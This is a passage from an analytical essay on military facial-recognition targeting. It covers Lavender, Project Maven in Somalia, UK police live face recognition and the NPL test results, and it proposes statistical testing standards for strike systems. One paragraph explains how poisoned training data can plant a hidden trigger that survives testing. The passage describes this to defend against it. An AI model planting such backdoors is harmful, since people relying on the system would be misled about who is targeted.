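The 10% is a share of the people Lavender marked, so it is not comparable with a false match rate or a false alert rate. The same 3,700 mistakes are only 0.16% of Gaza's population of about 2.3 million, and a defender of the system could quote that figure where a critic would quote 10%.

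The figure also doesn't measure the share of civilians among the people killed. Strikes on homes reportedly killed relatives who were on no list, and some people with a real link to Hamas had no fighting role. Andersin recounts that officers widened the definition of a Hamas operative until it included some police and civil defence workers. Reviewers who apply a wider definition will count more marked people as correctly identified, so the measured error rate can fall while the same civilians remain in danger.

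Reviewers may also have missed errors if they relied on the same intelligence as the software. One officer told +972 that most of Lavender's mistakes involved phones that had passed to someone else. A reviewer who looked only at the phone's history could easily make the same mistake.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was a militant. It told reporters in 2024 that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* reports that the army also argues its AI systems make its operations more precise.

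Part of the disagreement comes from the difference between written rules and practice. The military may have required an independent examination, and officers in a hurry may have cut it to 20 seconds. The military has not published the review logs or the results of the sample check, which could settle much of the disagreement.

### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that uses AI to find people and vehicles in drone footage, among other things. It mainly detects classes of object, so its record is only indirect evidence about face matching. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, used casualty records from Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, to see what happened after Maven reached Somalia in December 2017. The analysis compares the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose,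 Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures, from which the deaths per strike follow:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

If deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect the larger number of strikes, and the other 19 reflect the higher toll per strike. Maven could have contributed to the deaths from additional strikes even if it never misidentified anyone, because the Pentagon wanted it to find more targets and speed up attacks.

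But other changes at about the same time could each have increased civilian deaths, even without new software. President Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened the requirement of near certainty that the target was present and civilians would not be harmed. The administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and the military came to rely more on private contractors.

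The numbers are also small. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and chance could explain the rise to one in five. Nobody outside the military knows which of the 153 strikes used Maven. The analysis supports its cautious conclusion that there is no evidence the software reduced harm, but it can't show that the software increased harm.

A better study would compare strikes with and without Maven in the same place, over the same months and under the same rules. The military may not have the records needed for this comparison. In March 2026, Airwars reported that US forces said they had no way of knowing whether particular strikes had used AI. Yet in February 2024, the chief technology officer of US Central Command said publicly that Maven had helped identify the targets of strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. The Department of Defense later accepted that those strikes had caused one civilian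 casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

The evidence from an earlier raid is more detailed but disputed. During the 2019 operation against the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The commander on the ground then called in an attack. Shabibi connects this attack to Barakat, who told NPR that helicopters hit the vehicle in which two friends were driving him home from work. He lost his right arm, and both of them died. The US military rejected his claim.

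If Shabibi's account is correct, AI informed this attack directly, but it detected a vehicle and didn't identify anyone in it. Manson also reports that early Maven models were less than 30% accurate at detection in unfamiliar terrain. That figure may not apply to Somalia, since the developers first trained the models on footage from there.

### Drones that could carry a face matcher

Procurement records show military interest in putting face recognition on drones. In 2023 New Scientist reported that the US Air Force had contracted RealNetworks to adapt its face recognition software for small autonomous drones. The listed uses included special operations and intelligence gathering. The contract doesn't show that the drones entered service or that a face match could release a weapon.

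Press reports have also described the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition, as having face recognition. In 2021 a UN panel of experts wrote that forces in Libya had used weapons such as the Kargu-2 against retreating fighters. Neither the panel's account nor those of Lavender and Maven connect any attack to a face match. The lack of reports is weak evidence that no such strike has happened, because a military that can't say which strikes used AI is unlikely to publish the similarity score used in one.

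Britain plans a "digital targeting web" that would connect sensors to weapons. The government's 2025 announcement described faster decisions about targets and did not mention biometrics. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) criticises British plans over human control, the danger to civilians and the defence ministry's failure to record civilian harm. Without such records, the ministry would struggle to find out how often a new system had led it to the wrong person.

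Much of Ukraine's work on autonomy aims to keep a drone on its target after jamming cuts the pilot's radio link. Some drones also find targets themselves. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker said its Scout drone could recognise 64 types of Russian military object. As publicly described, these functions rely on the appearance of objects such as tanks, and none requires facial recognition.

### Live face recognition by British police

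British police openly use live face recognition. A camera, often on a marked van, films people walking towards it, and software compares their faces with a watchlist. Police in England and Wales scanned 4.6 million faces this way in 2024, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office.

The table combines POST's figures for the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, with figures from two trials. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* describes one, which used fixed cameras in Croydon. The results of the other, at London railway stations, come from Liang (2026), *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*.

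| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metropolitan Police, year to September 2025 | More than 3 million | 10 | 962 |
| Croydon trial | 470,000 | 1 | 173 |
| Railway stations | More than 500,000 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, 2,067 of 2,077 alerts (99.5%) were correct. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* gives another annual count, with 12 false alerts from more than three million faces. None of the 12 led to an arrest.

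Fewer than half of the correct alerts led to an arrest. Police put some people on a watchlist to check whether they are obeying a court order, and officers have no reason to arrest those who are. So even in policing, a correct match is often only the start of an inquiry.

The police counts leave out misses, because nobody knows how many people on the watchlist walked past unrecognised. They also contain too few false alerts to show whether some groups face more of them. The BBC reported that eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people. The Metropolitan Police replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

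That depends on how many of the people scanned, and how many of those on the watchlist, were Black. If 40% of the faces scanned had belonged to Black people and everyone had faced the same risk, there would have been about a 1% chance that eight or more of the ten were Black.

### The National Physical Laboratory's test

A facial recognition system's misses can be measured only in a test where someone knows who walked past the camera. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) covers software that Essex Police uses. The laboratory ran the software on video from five police deployments in London and Cardiff in 2022. It had recorded the video for an earlier test of software for the Metropolitan and South Wales forces (National Physical Laboratory, 2023).

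The laboratory had sent 401 volunteers through the crowds, most of them ten times. It measured misses by adding their photographs to a watchlist of about 180,000 police custody pictures, and false alerts by removing those photographs and running the video again. It then divided the false alert rate by ten to estimate the rate for a more realistic list of 18,000 pictures.

| Threshold | Share of listed volunteers' walks recognised | False alerts in the test | Estimated false alert rate with 18,000 pictures |
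| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 | 1 in 830 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 7 | 1 in 5,700 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 2 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0 | Below 1 in 20,000 |

The laboratory uses a threshold of 55 for its main results because some police deployments have used that setting. The estimate of 1 in 5,700 is based on only seven false alerts, from three people. The group averages imply that five of the seven alerts came from one Black woman, and that she triggered one on about half of her walks. Almost everyone else had none, so the average rate is a poor measure of any one person's risk.

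At a setting of 55, the laboratory found no statistically significant differences between groups, but with only seven false alerts, the test was unlikely to detect any. At 50, with a list of 18,000 pictures, about one in 375 searches of Black women's faces would produce a false alert. British police guidance suggests a rate below one in 1,000 in most situations, so the laboratory judged the software not equitable at that setting.

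At a threshold of 55, the test implies a false match rate of roughly one in 100 million comparisons. If the software scanned 10,000 people against a list of 1,000 names, as in the earlier example of a drone over a market town, it would produce about 0.1 false alerts and 4.5 correct ones. That means 98% of alerts would be right, compared with about 1% in the earlier example.

The test's custody pictures were evenly divided among six groups by sex and ethnicity. If everyone in the town and on the list belonged to one such group, and false matches occurred only within groups, there would be six times as many false alerts and 88% of alerts would be right, which is still much better than 1%. Searching a crowd for a few people can therefore work if the pictures are good enough for the software to find people at a very strict threshold.

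### Why the police results transfer poorly to war

Police put the camera where people walk towards it at close range. In the laboratory's test, all five days were bright and sunny. The laboratory had taken the volunteers' watchlist photographs on the same day, in good lighting, and had asked them not to look down at their phones as they approached. Even so, the share of walks recognised varied from 84% on one day to 93% on another, partly because different volunteers took part.

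A drone operator has less control over all of this. According to the New York Times, Israeli forces in Gaza also used Corsight's software, and officers said it worked poorly when footage was grainy or faces were partly covered. The forces may have used a different version from the one tested in Britain, but the officers' complaint is consistent with the results of the long-range tests.

Forces can also misapply a good test. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that Essex Police justified a threshold of 0.6 with the laboratory's results for NEC software, although the force used Corsight's. An army that based its threshold on tests of another product might not discover the mistake until after a strike.

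Systems used in war and policing differ most in what happens after an alert. In Croydon, police switched the cameras on only when officers were on the ground, according to the IET's *Facial recognition pilot in south London leads to 100 arrests*. An officer can walk up to someone, ask for a name and look at a document. The Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London* reports that after the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts, officers did not stop four of the people and spoke briefly to the other six.

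If the officers left those four alone because they could see that the match was wrong, they recognized four of the errors by sight and needed a conversation to discover the other six. Ten cases are too few for a reliable rate, and officers may stop people readily because a brief conversation does little harm. But an operator watching the man by the car through a drone's camera cannot talk to him.

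The police also learn from the conversation whether the software was right, so they can count its false alerts. After a drone strike, the attacking force would have to investigate to find out who the dead man was. If it recorded him under the name on the screen, it would count a false match as a success.

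## What testing could show that a system is accurate enough

A force that strikes on the basis of a biometric match may never learn that the match was wrong, so it has to measure the system's errors before the first strike. Existing rules require forces to test their weapons but don't specify what result would be good enough.

### What the existing rules ask for

Zwanenburg finds no international instrument that specifically regulates military biometrics or military AI. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. That leaves national policy and technical standards as the sources of specific rules.

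The main American text is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. The Department issued it in 2012 and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, last updated it in January 2023. The 2023 version requires measures that "provide sufficient confidence" that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons will function as anticipated in realistic environments against adversaries who adapt. Scharre (2023), who annotated the text for the think tank CNAS, points out that the older version used the stricter word "ensure". No test could meet that standard, since even a million trials without a mistake leave some chance of one. But the directive gives no error rate or confidence level, so each programme has to decide what is "sufficient".

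A drone with a watchlist might also avoid the directive's toughest review, the extra approval by senior officials that is mainly for autonomous weapons. The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, and a manufacturer could argue that 500 names on a list are such a group. The drone would still have to meet the testing requirement.

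CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recounts that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a new version of the text within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The government had not published the new version by late September, according to 谭 (2026), whose report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, cited the Washington Post. A week after the order, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Secretary Hegseth with concerns about a rapid revision and asked how the Department would reduce the risks if it sped up fielding or compressed testing.

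Proposed international rules on testing have weakened too. According to 谭, on the last day of the September session, American and Russian diplomats had provisions on predictable and reliable operation deleted from the UN draft. They also removed a requirement that people review AI-identified targets before a strike.

Britain's Ministry of Defence set out principles for military AI in a 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, and turned them into internal rules in 2024 with a directive, JSP 936. Under the policy, systems must perform within "acceptable performance parameters", which each project defines for itself.

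ISO/IEC 19795, the international standard for testing biometric systems, explains how to run and report a test but leaves others to set the pass mark. It distinguishes three kinds of test. A technology evaluation runs software on stored images, as NIST does. A scenario evaluation tests a complete system on volunteers in a simulation of its intended setting, and an operational evaluation measures the system with its real users in its actual setting. Only a technology evaluation is cheap enough to cover hundreds of thousands of people, but it does not test the live camera or the operator.

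None of these documents gives a maximum rate at which a system may pick out the wrong person for attack. British police guidance suggests a limit of one false alert per 1,000 searches, but a false alert there usually leads to a short conversation at most.

### Deciding what counts as an error

The test should count decisions to attack people whom the law protects from attack. These include a decision to attack a shopkeeper after a false match, and a decision to attack a correctly identified enemy commander who lies wounded. A test that only checks whether faces match would record the second case as a success. Testers record each moment at which the system, or the operator using it, would have fired.

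A supplier could pass a test that counts only false matches by setting the match threshold so high that the software never reports a match. The test crowd must therefore also include people on the list, and the system must find a minimum share of them to pass.

Commanders will want to know what share of attack decisions would be wrong, but in a test that share depends on how many listed people the testers put in the crowd. If half the volunteers are on the list, almost any matcher will look dependable. It is safer to measure errors per unlisted person scanned and work out from the mission how low that rate has to be.

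Suppose the force wanted 95% of alerts to be right in the two earlier examples, the market town and the house where an informant expects the commander. (The law contains no such figure, and one mistaken identity in 20 may be far too many.) At the house, the software gave 56 correct alerts over 100 operations while scanning other people 2,000 times, so it could give about three false alerts, a rate of 1 in 680. In the town, with 3.5 correct alerts and 9,995 unlisted people, the rate would have to be below about 1 in 54,000. A matcher with a false-alert rate of 1 in 10,000 would therefore be accurate enough for the house but not for the town, so the force has to approve software for a particular kind of mission rather than in general.

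### Fixing the conditions of use

Zwanenburg separates accuracy, how often a system gives the correct output, from robustness, how well it keeps up that performance outside the laboratory. *Report on the Conference on the Law Applicable to the Use of Biometrics* (Kajander, Zwanenburg and Myshina, 2026) records his warning at a 2025 conference that both are often lower in practice than advertised.

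A force can reduce this problem by allowing the system to be used in fewer conditions. In Murray's example, which Zwanenburg uses, the force allows face recognition by day and bars it at night. To test a system against that rule, the force needs to replace "day" with a measured light level, because a man in a doorway at noon may be in worse light than a man in the street at dusk. It also needs measurable limits for range, camera angle, the number of pixels across the face, the age of the stored photograph and the length of the list. The software should enforce these limits, since an operator who has been chasing a commander for a month has a strong reason to overlook them.

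Directive 3000.09 already contains a rule of this type. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time, area and other constraints that its commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Scharre notes that the original version of this provision covered only time.

The ICRC also wants to confine autonomous weapons to situations where no civilians are present. It observes that most such weapons in service are already used this way, usually against objects such as missiles and radars. This limit would leave almost no use for an autonomous weapon with a face matcher, because face matching is meant to pick one person out of a population.

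Limits can also apply to each picture. Suppose 80% of the people a drone scans give good pictures, with a false alert rate of 1 in 20,000, and 20% give poor ones, with a rate of 1 in 500. The overall rate is then about 1 in 2,300, and the poor pictures cause 91% of the false alerts. If the software withholds results from poor pictures, the rate falls to 1 in 25,000 people scanned.

The test has to count the people for whom the software withholds a result, and any of them who are on the list count as misses. If the software keeps filming until it gets a picture it accepts, the whole encounter counts as one trial, however many frames it takes.

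These figures assume that the software can identify poor pictures. Pictures that look bad to people are sometimes usable, and ones that look good may not be, so testers would have to check the withholding rule on the force's own equipment and then freeze it before the final test.

### Finding the right people

Most of the unlisted volunteers should be of the same sex, age range and ancestry as the people on the list, for the reasons given earlier. Relatives should be tested separately because even a small number of them can cause many false alerts. If 2% of the people near the commander's house are his brothers and cousins, and the software wrongly matches 5% of such relatives to him, they alone produce a false alert rate of 1 in 1,000. Even if the software never mismatched a stranger, that rate would be ten times a pass mark of 1 in 10,000.

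Testers probably cannot recruit the commander's brothers. They could instead enrol several hundred volunteers as pretend targets and ask each to bring male relatives. They should report the result for relatives separately, because an average over the whole crowd would depend on how many relatives came.

Finding thousands of people from the right region is harder. Emigrant communities are one source. National identity registers are far larger, but the law may forbid their use. India's register holds data on 1.3 billion people, and Kajander and colleagues describe a law that restricts it to civilian and welfare purposes and requires separate authorisation for each national security use.

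An army might want to test its system on photographs it has taken at checkpoints, where people cannot freely refuse. Zwanenburg suggests that Article 27 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, which entitles protected civilians to respect for their persons, may limit the collection of such information. Without a limit, an army could use testing meant to protect civilians from false matches to justify photographing all of them.

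### Testing from the camera to the decision

Salih and colleagues, whose indoor drone responds to one operator's gestures, show how much a result can depend on the choice of test pictures. Their gesture software was right 99.7% of the time on frames held back from one of the recording sessions used to train it. That figure was inflated because frames taken milliseconds apart are nearly identical, so the test frames closely matched frames used in training. Accuracy averaged 91.0% on sessions not used in training. On video transmitted by the drone, it was 78.3% on the ground and later 85.0% in the air.

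The software also made different errors in flight than on the ground. On the ground, it tended to read the gesture for "right" as "back", and the researchers predicted in writing that it would do the same in flight. Instead, it read "right" correctly in 98.5% of frames and had trouble with "back". A force that tested a targeting system only on the ground might prepare its operators for different errors from the ones the system would make in flight.

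Another weakness of the drone appears only when its parts work together. It checks that its operator's face and a hand are both in view, but not that the hand belongs to the operator. A targeting system that required both a matched face and a rifle could have the same gap. It might treat the farmer from the earlier example as taking part in hostilities because the man beside him at the market was carrying a gun. Testing the face matcher and the rifle detector separately would not reveal this, so testers would have to stage the scene with the whole system running.

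The operator is also part of the chain, and the hardest part to test. If the software gives a false alert for one person in 1,000, a trial with 30,000 people produces only about 30 false alerts, too few to measure precisely how often operators approve them. Lowering the threshold would produce more, but the additional people flagged would resemble the targets less closely, so operators would probably recognize these errors more easily than the ones they would see in the field.

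CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon updated to count the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. This would be an improvement for face matching, because a force would find it harder to test the drone thoroughly but leave out the laptop that matches a face to a name.

### How many people a test needs

Suppose a system passes if it makes errors on fewer than 1 in 10,000 unlisted people scanned. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers usually ask for 95% confidence, so they find the value of *p* at which a test would produce no errors only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Bringing 3/*n* down to 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 trials without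 an error.

A test that allows no errors will fail many good systems by bad luck. Allowing a few errors is fairer to the supplier but takes more people:

| Errors allowed | People needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 100,000 | Chance of passing if it is 1 in 20,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30,000 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 92% | 32% |
| 3 | 77,500 | 99% | 46% |

In each row, a system whose true error rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing. The testers must choose the row before testing starts. If they plan for 30,000 people, see one error and then recruit another 17,400 to try to pass under the next row, the chance that such a system passes rises above 5%.

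These figures cover one group of people in one set of conditions. Testing three groups, each filmed by day and at dusk, means testing six combinations, which takes 180,000 people if no errors occur. The 95% confidence level still applies to each combination separately. If all six true error rates were at the limit, there would be about a 26% chance that at least one combination passed. Keeping that chance to 5% would take about 48,000 people per combination, or 287,000 in all.

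To show an error rate below 1 in 680 for the house, a force would need to test the system on about 2,000 people without an error. This would be a large but ordinary trial, and the force could compare those people with the actual commander's photograph instead of a volunteer's. Showing a rate below 1 in 54,000 for the town would take about 163,000 people, 16 times as many as the drone is supposed to scan. A force that could not run a trial of that size would have no statistical grounds for saying that its system was accurate enough for the town, however well the system had performed elsewhere.

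### Why more pictures do not replace more people

An early test set in the BRIAR programme, which made the long-range recordings described earlier, had 644 people. If a system scanned each of them once without error, the 95% upper bound on its error rate would be about 1 in 215.

Suppliers can make a small test sound much larger by counting comparisons rather than people. Those 644 people form 207,046 pairs, and with 20 pictures of each person there are 83 million comparisons between different people. In the same way, a laboratory with only 245 volunteers could count 29,890 pairs, apply the 3/*n* rule and announce a rate of 1 in 10,000.

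The rule assumes that trials are independent, and these aren't. Suppose one man in 500 looks so much like somebody on the watchlist that he sets off a false alert whenever the drone sees him, while nobody else ever does. A test group of 644 people has a 28% chance of containing no such man. The test would then record no errors, whether it used one picture of each person or 20, even though the true rate was 1 in 500. This pattern is plausible, because one woman apparently caused five of the seven false alerts in the British laboratory test of Corsight's software.

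Statisticians have a rough correction for repeated measurements of the same people. If each person provides *m* trials, and the results for one person have a correlation of *r*, then *n* trials count as about *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Filming 3,000 people ten times each gives 30,000 trials. At a correlation of 0.5, these count as about 5,500 independent trials, so a test with no errors would support an error rate of 1 in 1,800, not 1 in 10,000.

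Adding new people to the watchlist helps more than adding pictures of people already on it. An oversized list like the National Physical Laboratory's is a sensible way to get more information from a few hundred volunteers, provided the added faces resemble the volunteers as much as the real list would resemble the local population. But testers can't learn much from it about kinds of people who are missing from the volunteers altogether.

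A practical programme would probably combine two tests. The first would compare many thousands of stored photographs of local people with the list to find out how often people look alike. The second would film perhaps 2,000 volunteers from the real drone to find out how much the camera, distance and weather reduce accuracy. Multiplying the two results requires assuming that bad pictures affect everyone about equally, which nobody has shown. The estimate would still be far better than one from either test alone.

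### Disguise and sabotage

Directive 3000.09 calls for tests against adaptive adversaries, so some volunteers should try to beat the system. A separate team could pay people on the pretend watchlist to avoid recognition, and others to pass as somebody else. Zwanenburg lists methods they might use. Presentation attacks imitate another person's features, for instance with an AI-generated face. Adversarial inputs, such as glasses or a hat with a specially designed pattern, make the software misread the image.

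A third method, which Zwanenburg calls model poisoning, happens before the test begins. An attacker adds malicious pictures to the training data, which can make the software respond wrongly to a signal that only the attacker knows. A poisoned matcher might perform perfectly in a test with 30,000 volunteers because none of them is wearing the signal. Testing more volunteers would not help, so the force would have to control where its training data came from.

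The 3/*n* rule doesn't apply when an opponent is trying to fool the system, because it assumes that people in the field will resemble those in the test, and an opponent looks for whatever the test left out. If the team finds a trick that works, the force has learned of a real weakness, but a failure to find one shows only that these people couldn't do it with the time and money they had.

### Who runs the test

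The supplier wants to sell the system and the requesting unit wants to use it, so neither should run the test or set the pass mark. An independent evaluator would keep its test images secret, as NIST does, and would publish the pass mark before anyone saw a result.

Testing would also have to limit repeat attempts. A system whose true error rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing one test, but if its supplier can enter it in 14 fresh tests, it has about an even chance of passing at least once. Reporting every attempt would let a buyer see how many tests the system had failed.

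Salih and colleagues give a small example of fixing a test in advance. Before comparing their two gesture classifiers in flight, they wrote down the main measure, the sample size, the frozen software and the grounds for excluding a trial. They then reported that their main prediction had failed. They also admit that they never put the plan under version control, which would have given it a dated history, and that they had to change part of the procedure afterwards. This hardly matters for a hobby drone, but an outside body should hold the plan from the start when the system is a weapon.

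Such a body needs staff. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office found the Pentagon office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. That office might not run the tests itself, but three people could not check many of them.

### Testing again after the system enters use

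Directive 3000.09 requires new testing if a system's operating state changes, for example through machine learning. A face matcher can also change in less obvious ways, such as when an update shifts its scores or a new camera compresses video differently.

The watchlist changes most often, perhaps every day, so a force cannot run a field trial each time. It can still easily check each new name by comparing the new photograph with its archive of local people who are not on the list. Suppose the force permits one false alert per 10,000 people scanned and has 500 names on the list. Each name can then produce, on average, no more than one false match per 5 million comparisons. If a new photograph matches three people in an archive of 30,000, that entry alone has a false match rate of about 1 in 10,000, which is the limit for the whole list. The force should find a better photograph or leave the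 name off. This check would catch the worst entries, but an archive of 30,000 is too small to show that an entry with no matches is within its share of the limit.

Strikes themselves produce evidence, but at the risk of killing misidentified people. If investigators examined 60 strikes and found no mistaken identity, they could conclude only that the error rate was probably below 5%. Fewer strikes can reveal a high error rate. If a force believed that 1% of its strikes hit the wrong person, and two of the first ten did, the chance of this happening by luck would be about 1 in 230, and the force should stop using the system at once. It would find this out only if it investigated every strike, or a random sample, and established who had died without relying on the system's identification.

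A force can learn much more from alerts that don't lead to a strike. It could run the matcher for several months on unarmed flights and have patrols check the identity of some of the people it named. If it already uses the same software at checkpoints, soldiers there can look at documents and ask questions, and each error they find costs somebody an hour instead of their life. (As Gaza showed, a wrong match at a checkpoint can also lead to an arrest and an interrogation, so this isn't free of harm.)

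### What the objections leave standing

An enemy can change the conditions as soon as the test is over. Fighters may start to wear scarves or stay indoors until dusk, and shelling may fill a street with smoke. This is a good reason to give every test result an expiry date. The test remains useful because its limits on light, range and picture quality still apply, and the system can report when it is leaving the tested conditions. If the system withheld 20% of its results in the trial and now withholds 60%, the commander should suspend its use until the force knows what has changed.

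The objection about legal status is more serious, because testing on volunteers, however many, cannot show whether the commander's file is right. If 10% of the names in that file are wrong and only one alert in 900 is a false match, improving the matcher further is almost pointless.

The list can be tested separately with far less equipment. If a random check of 225 names from a list of 500 found no mistakes, it would give 95% confidence that fewer than five names on the list were wrong. But reviewers who rely on the same informant as the original analysts will repeat the informant's errors. Testing whether a system recognizes surrender and injury is harder still. Actors can stage the usual gestures, but testers cannot draw a random sample of people who will be wounded in the future, so the results carry no statistical guarantee.

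Secrecy stops outsiders from checking any of this. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies Directive 3000.09 and which weapons it has reviewed. Some of the secrecy is reasonable. If a force announced that its drones could not recognise anyone more than 40 degrees off the camera's line, its enemies could use that limit to avoid being recognised.

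A force could publish its test method, the number of people in each group, the pass mark and whether the system passed, without revealing the range or angle at which the system fails. It could show the rest to cleared inspectors or a parliamentary committee. NIST already publishes detailed results from tests on photographs that nobody outside the agency can see. If a force releases nothing, outsiders have no reason to believe its claim that the system is accurate.

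### The comparison with soldiers

Defenders of these systems can reply that no army requires a soldier to view 30,000 civilians without misidentifying one. Soldiers sometimes shoot the wrong person, and if software made half as many mistakes, withholding it until it passed a much harder test could lead to more deaths.

Testing should compare the software with what the force would otherwise do. People are poor at matching strangers' faces, which is a reason to test soldiers too but does not justify exempting the software. Psychologists have already tested how well passport officers match faces, and an army could test drone crews in the same way. The evaluator could show the same recorded encounters to crews with the software and crews without it, run the software alone as well, and count the wrong attack decisions and missed targets for each. If crews with the software made fewer mistakes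 of both kinds, the duty to take feasible precautions would favour using it.

A drone with the same error rate as a soldier would be more dangerous, because it looks at far more people. A soldier who wrongly identifies one man in 100, and who looks at 20 men on each patrol, makes on average one mistake every five patrols. A drone that wrongly identifies one person in 10,000 makes on average one mistake each time it scans a town of 10,000. The drone's error rate is one hundredth of the soldier's, but a scan produces five times as many errors as a patrol because it covers 500 times as many people.

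Drones with the same software will all make the same mistake about the same person, so a second drone cannot serve as a check on the first. A second soldier may not repeat the first one's mistake, because some mistakes are particular to the individual. But shared software also makes testing easier, because a result for one copy holds for every copy that uses the same camera and settings, whereas an army would have to test its soldiers one at a time.

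The comparison also assumes that the strike would happen anyway. If a patrol would otherwise have gone to arrest the commander, or if nobody would have noticed the man by the car had the drone not been there, the alternative to a mistaken strike is no strike. An evaluator who compares only crews that have already been told to attack somebody will miss this difference. The test would have to include ordinary days, when crews should attack no one.
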